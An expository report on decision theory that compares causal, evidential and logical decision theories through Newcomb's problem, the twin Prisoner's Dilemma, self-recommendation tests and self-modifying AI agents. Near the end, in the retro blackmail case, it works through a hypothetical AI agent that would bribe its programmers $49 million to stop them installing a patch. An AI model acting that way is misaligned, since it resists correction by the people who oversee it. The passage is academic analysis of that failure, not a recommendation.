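# Does a decision theory that cannot change under philosophical argument limit an agent's power?

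## What it means for an agent to have a fixed decision theory

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should rationally choose among its options, given its beliefs and goals. In *Decision Theory FAQ*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88 (2013) divide the subject into a normative branch (what an ideal agent would choose), a descriptive branch (how people actually choose) and a prescriptive branch (how imperfect agents could choose better). Arguments about which decision theory is correct belong to the normative branch.

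In a narrower sense, *a* decision theory is a rule that takes an agent's options, beliefs and goals and returns the options that are rational. The main rivals all have the agent maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. To get the expected utility of an act, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products:

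EU(A) = Σ P(O, supposing A) × V(A and O)

A is the act, O ranges over the possible outcomes, and V is the value to the agent of doing A and getting O. There is more than one way to interpret "supposing" that the agent does A, and different interpretations yield different decision theories. The difference hardly matters to a homeowner deciding whether to buy fire insurance, because a fire is about as likely with a policy as without one. It matters a great deal in Newcomb-like problems, where something the act can't causally affect, such as a prediction or a copy's choice, depends on how the agent decides.

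### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the original case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In Muehlhauser and crazy88's version, a machine called Omega, which is extremely good at predicting what people do, presents two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. Omega put the million in box B if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and left box B empty if it predicted the agent would take both. Omega has since left, and nothing can change the contents. The agent has watched a thousand earlier games, and Omega predicted all of them correctly.

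Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Taking a box cannot cause money to appear in it, so a CDT agent assigns the same probability, q, to box B being full whichever act it considers. Counting a dollar as one unit of utility, taking only box B has an expected utility of 1,000,000q, and taking both has an expected utility of 1,000,000q + 1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 for every value of q, so the CDT agent takes both. Omega will have foreseen this and left box B empty, so the agent gets only $1,000.

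Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected utility, where the act itself counts as evidence about the state of the world. Taking only box B is excellent evidence that the box is full. If Omega never errs, taking only box B is worth $1,000,000 under EDT and taking both boxes is worth $1,000. Suppose instead that Omega predicts correctly with probability r, whichever way the agent chooses. Then taking only box B is worth $1,000,000r and taking both is worth $1,000,000(1 − r) + $1,000, so EDT recommends taking only box B when r exceeds 0.5005. EDT therefore disagrees with causal decision theory even when Omega predicts only slightly better than chance.

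Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories on which the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its own algorithm wherever anyone runs or predicts that algorithm. Omega made its prediction by modelling how the agent decides, so the algorithm gives the same answer in Omega's model as it does in front of the boxes. If that answer is "only box B", the box is full. An LDT agent therefore reaches the same figures as the EDT agent, $1,000,000 for taking only box B and $1,000 for taking both, but does so by asking what its algorithm controls.

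Nozick put the problem to many people. Almost all of them found the answer obvious, and they split nearly evenly over what it was.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy

A second case needs only a copy of the agent, so it may look less like a trick than Newcomb's problem, which needs a machine with astonishing foresight. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a deterministic agent playing this game once against an exact copy of itself. Each player knows that the other is identical, and each cares only about its own payoff.

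Neither player's move causes the other's, so a CDT agent assigns some probability p to the copy cooperating and holds p constant while it compares its own two moves. Cooperating is worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), which is 2p + 1. Defecting is better by one unit for any p, so both players defect and each gets 1. An EDT agent treats its own cooperation as conclusive evidence of the copy's, and an LDT agent treats the two moves as one output of one algorithm. Both agents therefore compare 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperate.

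Soares and Fallenstein object that the causal calculation gives weight to outcomes that cannot occur. Two identical deterministic programs in identical positions cannot make different moves, so the payoffs of 3 and 0 are impossible. They acknowledge that many decision theorists think it is rational to defect against one's own copy. They also agree with CDT in one version of the case. If someone can edit one player's code after the copying but before the game, that person should make the player defect, because the edit breaks the link between the two moves.

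Cooperating can yield more than defecting even when the players' moves are imperfectly correlated. Suppose the other player makes the same move as the agent 90% of the time. Cooperating then yields 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, and defecting yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Cooperating yields more as long as the moves match more than 75% of the time.

### Where EDT and LDT part

EDT and LDT agree in both of these cases, but they disagree in a medical example that Muehlhauser and crazy88 take from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. In a fictional study, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of people who do not. A second study finds that a certain gene causes both the abscesses and a liking for gum. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of abstainers. Among people without it, 8% of chewers die, compared with 11%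 of abstainers. Chewing gum therefore slightly lowers the risk for both groups, but it is also evidence of having the gene, so a simple EDT agent abstains. A CDT agent chews, and so does an LDT agent, because the gene is neither a copy of the agent's algorithm nor a prediction of its output. Some defenders of EDT deny that it recommends abstaining. Ellery Eells, for example, argued that an agent with enough self-knowledge already has the evidence that its act would supply.

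LDT is the least finished of the three. One member of the family is updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. According to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a discussion among researchers, an agent using it asks what it would have committed itself to before making any observations, and then does that. The same discussion describes functional decision theory, a term that Yudkowsky and Soares introduced in 2017, as an umbrella for approaches of this sort. To apply any of them, an agent has to work out what would be true if its algorithm returned a different answer from the one it actually returns. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that nobody had a fully satisfactory formal account of such "logical counterfactuals". CDT has a cleaner procedure, at least on paper. The agent draws a graph of causes, removes the links that lead into its act, sets the act directly and works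 out which effects change.

### Three ways for an agent to change

A CDT agent that keeps losing to its own copies might change in several ways, and only some of them touch its decision theory.

An agent with a fixed decision theory can still learn. It may discover that Omega exists, how often Omega is right, or that its opponent runs the same code. These discoveries change its beliefs but not the rule that turns beliefs into choices. More learning therefore won't make a CDT agent take one box in Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent and an EDT agent can agree on every fact, including that people who take one box leave with more money, and still choose differently. No machine can run CDT in full, because that would require complete knowledge of the world and an evaluation of every possible act, so real systems could only approximate it. A system that gets better at calculation may approximate CDT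 more closely, but it doesn't switch to another theory.

An agent can also rewrite itself because its present decision theory recommends it. Soares and Fallenstein describe a CDT agent that knows someone is about to copy it and make it play the Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy. If it does nothing, both players will defect and it will get a payoff of 1. If it first rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, the copy will inherit the rewrite and it will get 2. The rewrite comes before the copying and causes the better result, so CDT recommends giving up CDT. A decision theory is self-recommending if it permits an agent to choose that same theory when deciding which one to use, and CDT is not self-recommending in this case. "Son of CDT" is the usual name for the procedure a CDT agent would choose to turn itself into.

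An argument can also persuade an agent to change its decision theory. Suppose a CDT agent facing Newcomb's problem reads the case for LDT. The argument is that Omega has modelled the procedure that produces the agent's choice, so the agent should choose the output it would like Omega to have found. CDT gives the agent no reason to act on this, because taking only box B still means forgoing the $1,000 in box A. If the agent is convinced anyway and takes only box B, it has accepted the argument as showing that CDT was wrong about what counts as a good choice.

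This report distinguishes three kinds of agent, all of which can learn facts. A **frozen agent** never changes its decision theory. A **theory-bound agent** changes its decision theory only when its present theory recommends the change. An **open agent** may change its decision theory because an argument convinces it, even if its present theory does not recommend the change.

A frozen agent can still act on its surroundings. Before the copying, it could sign a contract that fines either player two units for defecting. Defecting would then be worth 2p − 1 and cooperating 2p, so an unaltered CDT agent would cooperate. This is a precommitment, a step taken now that settles how the agent will act later, and it requires no change of theory. A theory-bound agent can read philosophy, and can even hand its decision procedure to a committee of philosophers if its present theory implies that doing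 so is worthwhile. Unlike the open agent, it does not change its decision theory in response to a good argument if its present theory gives it no reason to adopt the conclusion.

### Power, and why it is a separate question from truth

Power here means how well an agent achieves its goals, whatever they are, across the situations it is likely to meet. When we compare the power of these agents, we hold their goals constant. The agent that cooperates with its copy does so because it prefers a payoff of 2 to a payoff of 1, not because it has become kinder.

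The words "across the situations" keep luck out of the measure. Muehlhauser and crazy88 repeat a textbook example in which King Carl of Sweden, in 1700, led 8,000 men against a Russian army about ten times as large. A blizzard blinded the Russians and he won. His decision was right in the sense that it had the best outcome, but it was irrational given what he knew, and a general who habitually made such attacks would not succeed for long. The measure also makes power relative to an environment. Where nobody predicts or copies an agent, CDT and LDT may never produce different results. An agent that often meets cases like the gum study does worse by using simple EDT, so a ranking of decision theories in one environment need not hold in another.

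Whether a decision theory makes an agent powerful is also a separate question from whether the theory is correct. Supporters of EDT like to ask supporters of CDT why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. One reply is that Omega has set up a game that rewards irrationality, and that a rational person can lose such a game without having made a mistake. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn objected that it "must be poor rationality that complains about the reward for irrationality". Yudkowsky similarly holds that an agent that is supposed to maximise utility should end up with utility, however defensible its reasoning. The two camps still disagree about whether winning is the test of a correct theory.

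We can compare how much power agents have without settling which decision theory is correct. A supporter of causal decision theory (CDT) can agree that agents who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer, while denying that this makes their choice rational. Similarly, an agent could have less power because it holds the correct theory, if there is one.

### Why not leave the repair to the agent?

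If a decision theory makes an agent lose, and the agent is clever and able to rewrite itself, we would naturally expect it to notice and fix the fault. Soares and Fallenstein raise this as an objection to their own research programme, which aims to work out the right decision theory before anyone builds a very capable AI system. The objection is that programmers don't need to understand decision theory better, because they could delegate the problem to the system, which has every incentive to improve the way it makes decisions. They strengthen the objection with a point from the philosopher Brian Skyrms: choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision problem, so an agent that is good at decisions should be able to solve it.

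Eli Tyre later asked much the same question on LessWrong about the early Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then known. Its researchers imagined a "seed AI" that would improve itself step by step into a superintelligence. They expected many of its original parts to be flawed, and expected it to find and replace them. Yet they thought people had to get its decision theory right beforehand, reportedly for fear that an AI with a bad one might give in to threats or fail to cooperate with other AIs. This surprised Tyre, because the researchers had noticed such weaknesses by thinking about them, and a seed AI could presumably do the same and change its decision theory accordingly.

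A seed AI might revise its decision theory in two ways. It is theory-bound if it assesses each possible change using the decision theory it already has. It is open if it does philosophy as the researchers did, and can accept an argument for changing its theory even when its present theory gives it no reason to. Even if a clever agent can repair itself, theory-bound repair may not be enough.

This affects how one should count the cost of ignoring philosophical argument. Take three agents, one of each kind, that start with the same theory, beliefs and goals and face the same situations, and write F, B and O for the power of the frozen, theory-bound and open agent. The open agent's lead over the frozen one has two parts:

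O − F = (B − F) + (O − B)

B − F is the value of the repairs that the starting theory recommends by itself. If a CDT agent can rewrite itself before the copying, F is 1 and B is 2, and an open agent that cooperates also gets 2. The frozen agent's loss of one unit is not due to its being closed to argument, since the theory-bound agent is equally closed and still gets 2. Only O − B measures what an agent loses by refusing to let argument change its decision theory. This quantity need not be positive, because an open agent can also be argued out of a good theory.

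## Whether a decision theory would choose itself

How well a theory-bound agent can repair itself depends on how its present theory ranks the alternatives. We can find this ranking by treating the available theories as options in a decision problem and applying the present theory to it. A self-recommending theory is an acceptable choice by its own standard. A self-undermining theory rules itself out, so a theory-bound agent that has one will drop it if the agent is able to change.

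### The origin of the test

The philosopher David Lewis described a test of this kind in 1971, in *Immodest Inductive Methods*. An inductive method uses a sample, such as balls drawn from an urn, to estimate what the whole population is like. We can also use a method to estimate its own accuracy and that of its rivals. Lewis called a method immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any of them. He argued that anyone who trusts a method that estimates a rival to be more accurate should trust that estimate too and switch to the rival. He compared such a method to a consumer magazine that names a competing magazine as a best buy and rates itself unacceptable.

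Passing the test is much weaker evidence. Lewis wrote that "immodesty is too easy to come by", and in some cases the only immodest method in the family he studied was one he thought unreasonable to adopt.

Skyrms (1982) remarked that choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision problem. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) quotes the passage, in which Skyrms calls a sequence of decision problems a "world" and the choice of a theory for all of them the "world decision problem". A theory can recommend itself for one world and a conflicting theory for another. For example, CDT recommends itself to an agent whose only decisions concern fire insurance, but not to an agent that someone is about to copy for a Prisoner's Dilemma.

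### Why one bad result does not settle the matter

A more familiar way to attack a decision theory is to find a situation where it does badly. *On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023) illustrates this with maximin, which uses no probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is best. An agent first chooses between 1 unit of utility for sure and a bet that gives 3 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't. It then chooses between another sure unit and a bet that gives 3 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. Maximin picks the sure unit both times, because each bet's worst outcome is 0, and the agent ends up with 2. Taking both bets would have given it 3 whatever the weather, because exactly one of them would have won. The result is bad even by maximin's own standard, because maximin would pick the two bets if the agent had to choose between them and the two sure units as packages.

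Pettigrew thinks arguments like this prove less than they seem to. The example concerns one pair of choices, and a decision theory that handles those badly may make up for it in others. His later lecture in *Choosing from a point of view* (Pettigrew 2025) contains a case where this happens. A bookmaker charges £1 for a bet that pays £3. The agent thinks a tennis player is as likely to win as to lose, but it gives so much extra weight to bad outcomes that it declines any such bet. If the bookmaker offers one bet on her winning and another on her losing, the agent declines both and misses a certain profit of £1. But the agent thinks the bookmaker is just as likely to offer two bets on her winning. In that case, accepting both would earn £4 if she wins and lose £2 if she loses. By the agent's own standard, the one-in-four chance of losing £2 outweighs what the bets could earn, so it prefers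 declining to any other policy it could carry out.

To decide whether a decision theory's good results make up for its bad ones, we have to weigh its performance in different situations without knowing which will arise. Decision theories are themselves rules for this sort of weighing, and using a rival theory would beg the question, so Pettigrew uses the theory under examination to evaluate itself.

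### The meta decision problem

In Pettigrew's set-up, the agent knows that it will face one choice between two options, and that the world is in one of two states, s₁ or s₂. Every utility lies between 0 and 1. A problem is written as (a, b; c, d), where the first option yields a in s₁ and b in s₂, and the second yields c in s₁ and d in s₂.

In the *meta decision problem*, the options are decision theories. The agent is uncertain which problem it will face, whether s₁ or s₂ is actual, and which option it will pick if its theory permits both. It treats these three uncertainties as independent. The utility of adopting a theory is the utility of whatever option the theory leads the agent to pick.

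Expected utility theory passes this test. If μ(D) is the agent's probability of facing problem D, the expected utility of adopting a theory T is

V(T) = Σ μ(D) × EU(the option T picks in D)

(With infinitely many possible problems, an integral replaces the sum.) In every problem, expected utility theory picks an option with the highest expected utility, so no rival theory can have a larger term anywhere in the sum, or a larger total. In Pettigrew's example, a patient thinks there is a 40% chance they have one illness and a 60% chance they have another. On a scale from 0 to 10, the first medicine has utility 9 against the first illness and 3 against the second, and the second medicine has 0 and 10. The expected utilities are 5.4 and 6. A theory that picks the first medicine has 0.6 less expected utility in this problem, and it can't make up the difference elsewhere, because it can at best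 equal expected utility theory in every other problem. This result holds whatever probabilities the agent assigns to the problems it might face.

Pettigrew also argues that a self-undermining theory, which forbids its own use, cannot be correct. If it were, the options it forbids would be exactly the irrational ones, so it would be irrational to choose by the correct theory of rational choice, which Pettigrew thinks is absurd. Pettigrew's set-up assumes that anyone who adopts a theory always picks an option the theory permits, which rules out the reply that using the correct theory could be irrational because the calculations are too hard.

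### Theories that are sensitive to risk

Many people would take 1 unit of utility for sure over a coin toss for 3 units or nothing, even though the coin toss has an expected utility of 1.5. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory permits this. It values an option by taking its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well instead of by the probability itself. If r(p) = p², the coin toss is worth 0 + 0.5² × 3 = 0.75, so the agent takes the sure unit.

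In Pettigrew's calculations this theory undermines itself. He considered functions of the form r(p) = pᵐ, where an exponent above 1 makes the agent averse to risk, one below 1 makes it seek risk, and 1 gives expected utility theory. By its own standard, an agent with exponent 2 would do better to use any exponent between about 1.2 and 2, and an agent with exponent 0.5 would do better with any between 0.5 and 1.1. Each agent prefers a milder version of its own attitude, although the agent with exponent 2 does not prefer expected utility theory. Pettigrew had no general proof, only calculations for particular exponents and particular assumptions about which problems the agent will face.

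*Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek 2025), the peer-reviewed successor to his paper, contains a simpler argument that applies to a much wider class of risk-sensitive theories. Suppose an investor may get a choice between two stocks. Safe pays £1 million whatever happens. Risky pays nothing if a certain company goes bust, which has a 1 in 11 chance of happening, and £5 million otherwise. Suppose also that she would take Risky if she got the choice.

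There is an 11% chance that the choice will come up, and otherwise she will get £1 million. She has to leave instructions for her stockbroker, who will choose for her. If she writes "Safe", she is certain to get £1 million. If she writes "Risky", she has a 1% chance of nothing, a 10% chance of £5 million and an 89% chance of £1 million. Many people prefer the certain million, a preference that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. If her theory endorses that preference, she should write "Safe", even though under the same theory she should take Risky if she were making the choice herself.

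Expected utility theory cannot produce this conflict. The 89% branch contributes the same amount to both instructions, so their expected utilities differ by 0.11 times the difference between the stocks' expected utilities, and the better stock always makes the better instruction. The argument also works if the investor would take Safe when faced with the choice. Pettigrew and colleagues then change the 89% branch so that it pays nothing, and her instructions give her either an 11% chance of £1 million or a 10% chance of £5 million. Most people who have Allais's preferences want the second, so she should write "Risky".

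A defender of risk-sensitive theories can object that these probabilities are contrived, and that real agents are uncertain about a broad range of decisions. Pettigrew and colleagues concede that they have no general result, but they repeated the earlier calculations for nine probabilities of s₁ and 25 distributions over the problems the agent might face. For every exponent they tried, the theory ranked some other strategy above its own.

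### Theories for vaguer uncertainty

Some philosophers think that an agent's uncertainty can be too vague for a single probability function, so they represent it with a set of probability functions. In 2023, Pettigrew examined six decision theories for such agents and found that five undermine themselves. The sixth uses the midpoint of the agent's range of probabilities, which makes it equivalent to expected utility theory.

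The 2025 paper upholds one of these verdicts firmly and softens two others. The firm one concerns Γ-maximin, which works out the lowest expected utility that any of the agent's probability functions assigns to each option, and picks the option for which this is highest. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Someone will draw one ball, and the agent will face one of these two choices, with a 50% chance of each:

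| Choice | Option | Red | Black | Yellow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | A | £10 | £0 | £0 |
| First | B | £1 | £11 | £1 |
| Second | C | £11 | £1 | £11 |
| Second | D | £0 | £10 | £10 |

Γ-maximin picks A over B in the first choice, because A is worth £3.33 on any mixture, whereas B is worth only £1 if there are no black balls. It picks D over C in the second, because D is worth £6.67 on any mixture, whereas C could be worth as little as £4.33. But before the agent knows which choice it will face, the plan "A or D" is worth £5 on average and the plan "B or C" is worth £6, whatever colour comes up. Γ-maximin therefore ranks the second plan higher, although it rejects B in the first choice and C in the second.

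The verdicts are softer for E-admissibility and maximality, two popular theories that often permit several options. E-admissibility permits any option that has the highest expected utility on at least one of the agent's probability functions. Maximality forbids an option only if a single alternative has higher expected utility on all of them. The 2023 paper assumed that the agent leaves the choice among permitted options to an unrelated tie-breaker. Pettigrew and colleagues point out that the agent could instead pick one of its probability functions and use it in every problem. This way of following the theories is acceptable by their own standards. Switching between functions from one problem to the next, or choosing at random, often fails by those standards. In his lecture, Pettigrew calls a theory strongly self-undermining if it condemns every way of following it, and weakly self-undermining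 if it condemns only some.

The theories that Pettigrew considers for agents with no probabilities, including maximin, pass the test. An agent that might face any problem with utilities between 0 and 1 might face one in which both options yield 0. Every theory yields 0 there, so every theory has the same worst case, and maximin permits the agent to keep maximin or adopt any of its rivals. Pettigrew shows that a stricter version of maximin, which also forbids an option if another is at least as good in every state and better in some, passes as well. Maximin can therefore pass even though it gives up a sure gain in the two bets on the weather. The theory that every available option is permissible also passes. Pettigrew therefore treats failure as grounds for rejecting a theory but gives little credit for success.

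### Causal and evidential decision theory

None of these results decides between CDT and EDT. Pettigrew works with Leonard Savage's 1954 version of expected utility theory, in which the state of the world does not depend on the agent's act. CDT and EDT assign the same expected utilities in such cases. In Newcomb's problem, however, the state does depend on the act, at least evidentially. Pettigrew leaves open whether either theory passes when states depend on acts, and in his lecture he raises the worry that every theory for such cases may undermine itself.

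Meacham gives reasons for that worry. He sets aside agents who expect to forget something, acquire different values or stray from their decision theory, because such agents may want to restrict their own future choices however good their theory is. Even for the remaining agents, both EDT and CDT sometimes fail to recommend themselves.

EDT would not choose itself in Allan Gibbard and William Harper's variant of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. Once the agent sees what is in box B, its choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves box B empty, so the agent gets $1,000. But before the agent looks, EDT ranks a policy of taking only box B, full or empty, above its own, because agents with that policy tend to find $1 million in the box.

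For CDT, Meacham uses a story from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time over two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her, and each piece is worth its share. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden and lose 10 units. Accepting any one piece adds that piece's value, whatever she does about the others, so a CDT agent accepts every piece and ends up with −9. A rule that accepts the first hundred pieces and declines the rest would bring her almost 1, and so is better by CDT's own standard.

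Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne don't blame decision theory for Eve's ruin. If she could bind herself (commit irrevocably to a future course of action), then under CDT she should bind herself to stop after some finite number of pieces. Meacham generalizes their defence into the *Binding Principle*, on which a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Under this principle, neither of the failures above would count against the theory concerned, since an EDT agent that could bind itself before looking into the boxes would bind itself to take only box B. The demand that a theory recommend itself would then apply only to agents who can bind themselves, and both theories meet it in the cases above.

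Meacham rejects the principle because an agent who can bind herself has more options, and so faces a different decision problem. If Eve would have been fine with a way to bind herself, that only shows she would have been fine in another situation. Meacham accepts a weaker principle, on which a bad result doesn't count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. That doesn't help CDT or EDT, because some theories do avoid these results without binding. His example is "cohesive decision theory", on which an agent should follow the strategy that looked best given its initial beliefs and values, whether or not it ever committed itself to that strategy. Updateless decision theory rests on much the same idea. Awkwardly, cohesive decision theory implies that an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar should go there, because going and not drinking is the best strategy,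 even if she expects to drink once she arrives.

### Can a true theory recommend breaking it?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argues that a theory can undermine itself and still be true. His example is the self-interest theory, on which each person has most reason to do whatever would make his own life go best. A person who never acts against his own interests may have a worse life as a result, for instance because nobody will trust him. Parfit calls a theory indirectly self-defeating when people who try to achieve the aims it gives them achieve those aims less well. The self-interest theory then implies that such a person should, if he can, make himself disposed to act against his interests sometimes. It also implies that acting on that disposition is irrational. Parfit sees no contradiction, because acquiring the disposition and acting on it are separate choices, and the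 theory can be right about both. He also imagines that Satan rules the universe and makes belief in the true theory of rationality have bad effects, and he argues that the theory would still be true.

Parfit's reply works best where the disposition has effects apart from the acts it leads to. For example, other people can see whether someone is trustworthy, and Omega can predict whether an agent will take one box. Pettigrew and colleagues note that CDT recommends paying, before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, for a pill that turns the agent into a one-boxer. They do not count this against CDT, because the pill causes the agent to face a better problem later. They object to theories that undermine themselves even when the agent's way of choosing has no influence on which problems it will face or what the options are worth. The investor and the urn are cases of that kind, and Parfit's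 reply does little for the theories that fail there, or for Eve, whose punishment depends only on which pieces she accepts.

### What the test implies about power

A failed test leads a theory-bound agent to make a change, which can bring a gain without any loss. In the urn case, a frozen agent that uses Γ-maximin averages £5. A theory-bound agent that can fix its plan before learning which choice it faces averages £6, whatever colour comes up. The value of theory-bound repair, B − F, is therefore £1.

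The change can also be for the worse. If the choice between the stocks comes up and the investor makes it herself, she takes Risky, which is worth about £4.5 million on average. If she has followed her theory and told the broker to pick Safe, she gets £1 million. If she values every pound equally, the repair has made her less powerful.

Passing the test is an even poorer guide to power, because an agent can lose a lot by following a theory that ranks itself first. Meacham describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes the prediction before the agent is born. The agent cannot affect the prediction, so CDT gives it no reason to bind itself to taking one box and ranks no policy above taking both. The frozen and the theory-bound CDT agents therefore both take two boxes and get $1,000 each, so B − F is zero. An open agent that would accept an argument for LDT takes only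 box B. If the prediction is correct, it gets $1,000,000, and O − B is $999,000.

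## What a causal agent will and will not change about itself

A CDT agent will rewrite itself to cooperate with a copy of itself that someone is about to make, but not to take one box once Omega has predicted its choice. Soares and Fallenstein explain this difference using only CDT's own way of evaluating acts, so more intelligence would not change the result.

### The same rewrite, before and after the copying

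Soares and Fallenstein give the agent two chances to rewrite itself, the first at time 1. At time 2 someone copies the agent. At time 3 the agent and the copy each get a second chance, and at time 4 they play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other.

At time 1, the agent accepts the rewrite because the copy will inherit it. Suppose it misses that chance. By time 3 the copy exists, and changing the agent's code will not change the copy's. The agent therefore treats the probability that the copy will cooperate as fixed, as it would in the game itself, and expects the rewrite to lower its utility by one unit. It declines, the copy declines for the same reason, and each gets 1 instead of 2.

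The agent has the same goals at time 1 and time 3, and it knows at both times that the other player is identical to it. The only difference is that it can causally affect the copy's behaviour at time 1 but not at time 3. Soares and Fallenstein use the term *optimization target* for an agent's preferences combined with its method of working out what would happen if it acted differently. A CDT agent's optimization target changes over time even when its preferences stay the same, because at each moment the agent holds fixed whatever it can no longer affect.

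At time 1, the agent expects its later self to defect if left alone, and it considers that a bad result. It would give up anything less than one unit of utility to prevent the defection, but at time 3 it would not accept the rewrite even if it had to give up nothing.

### Son of CDT

By the same reasoning, a CDT agent at any time t ranks its possible successors by the effects that becoming each one would have from t onwards. A successor that used ordinary CDT would keep recalculating as more of the world passed out of its reach, and would sometimes do things that the agent at t considers mistakes. The agent at t therefore prefers a successor that always does what would have been best according to the causal counterfactuals of time t, meaning what the agent's choices could still have affected at that moment.

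The result, Son of CDT, does well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after t and badly in those that began before. *Son of CDT*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, illustrates this with Newcomb's problem. Son of CDT takes only box B if Omega based its prediction on examining Son of CDT itself, but takes both boxes if Omega examined the original CDT agent and worked out what sort of successor it would write.

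Son of CDT takes one box only if Omega's prediction causally depends on the agent's rewrite of itself. Suppose the agent rewrites itself at seven in the morning, and Omega predicts its choice at eight using a copy of its code taken at six. The prediction comes after the rewrite but doesn't causally depend on it, so Son of CDT takes both boxes.

A CDT agent would not simply turn itself into an LDT agent, even though it can understand LDT and see that LDT agents get rich, because it evaluates the change using CDT. Suppose that Omega read the agent's code yesterday, predicted what the agent would turn itself into and how its successor would choose, and filled the boxes for a first game. Today the agent can rewrite itself. Tomorrow Omega will read whatever code the agent then has and fill the boxes for a second game. The resulting agent will play both games. Let q be the agent's probability that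 the first game's box B is full.

| What the agent becomes | First game, as the agent calculates it | Second game | Actual total if Omega predicted correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDT, unchanged | $1,000,000q + $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Son of CDT | $1,000,000q + $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| LDT | $1,000,000q | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

The agent holds q fixed, so becoming Son of CDT looks worth $1,000 more than becoming an LDT agent. The agent therefore becomes Son of CDT and ends up with $999,000 less than an agent that Omega had expected to become an LDT agent.

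In this example the frozen agent gets $2,000 and the theory-bound agent gets $1,001,000, so theory-bound repair is worth $999,000. An open agent that is persuaded of LDT can gain another $999,000, but only if Omega could tell from yesterday's code that the argument would persuade it. If Omega expected it to remain a CDT agent, box B in the first game is empty. An LDT agent that knows this takes both boxes in that game, because the prediction didn't depend on its present algorithm, and it finishes with $1,001,000, the same as Son of CDT. So in problems that have already begun, the open agent's advantage depends on whether others foresaw that it would change its mind.

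According to Arbital, if Son of CDT writes another agent, that agent also cares whether Omega's knowledge of it is causally downstream of the moment the original CDT agent wrote Son of CDT. However many times a theory-bound CDT agent rewrites itself, its successors will still treat everything before that moment as beyond their control.

### Counterfactual blackmail

An agent that handles all future problems well might seem good enough. Soares and Fallenstein use two blackmail cases to argue that it isn't.

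In *counterfactual blackmail*, an artificial agent has made a fortune on the stock market. An honest researcher who can perfectly predict an agent's behavior from its source code gets hold of this agent's code. The researcher has a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once deployed, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by sending the researcher $100 million within that time. The researcher is very risk-averse and deploys the virus only if the agent is practically certain to pay.

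Once the virus is out, paying costs the agent $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so CDT recommends paying. The researcher can read this in the code and therefore deploys the virus, and the agent loses $100 million. An agent that would refuse never receives the demand and loses nothing.

A CDT agent can repair this weakness if it acts before the researcher steals its code. Suppose it knows the theft will happen next week. If it rewrites itself today to refuse blackmail, the researcher will read the new code and not use the virus. CDT recommends the rewrite because it causes this outcome. If the agent were otherwise certain to face the blackmail, it would pay anything less than $100 million to make this change.

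### Retro blackmail and the refused patch

In the second case, *retro blackmail*, the researcher instead has the agent's *original* source code, from when it first started running. The agent knows the whole situation and gets a chance to rewrite itself after the researcher obtains this code but before the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus. The researcher knows about this chance and has to predict from the original code whether the agent will use it.

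The obvious fix is a patch that makes the agent refuse to pay. If the researcher could tell from the original code that the agent would install the patch, the researcher would not use the virus. Even so, a CDT agent declines to install the patch.

To see why, think of the researcher as running a simulated version of the agent, starting from the original code, to find out whether that version installs the patch. The real agent cannot causally affect what the simulated one does. Let q now be its probability that the simulated agent declines the patch. In that case the researcher expects payment and deploys the virus. If the simulated agent accepts, there is no virus, and it makes no difference what the real agent does. The real agent's expected losses, in millions of dollars, are therefore

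with the patch: 150q

without the patch: 100q

Declining the patch saves the agent $50q million, which is positive unless q is zero. A simulated agent that reasons the same way also declines, so the real agent can consistently believe that q is 1. Soares and Fallenstein note that the agent might hold this belief, depending on how it draws its graph of causes, and that it would then be willing to pay $49 million to *avoid* the patch. The limit is $50 million, the difference between the two losses. If programmers were about to install the patch and the agent bribed them with $49 million not to, it would then pay the blackmailer as well and lose $149 million in total, while calculating that it had saved $1 million.

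The $49 million figure depends on that belief about the simulation. At q = 0.5, the agent would pay at most $25 million. But any positive value of q is enough to make it refuse.

Considering the patch earlier, before the researcher gained access to the code, wouldn't help the agent either. CDT would still give it no reason to accept, because the original code was settled before the agent made its first choice, and no choice it makes can cause that code to be different. An outside commitment, such as a contract that fined the agent for paying blackmailers, fails in the same way. It would not change what the researcher reads, and the CDT agent would expect only to lose more once the virus was out.

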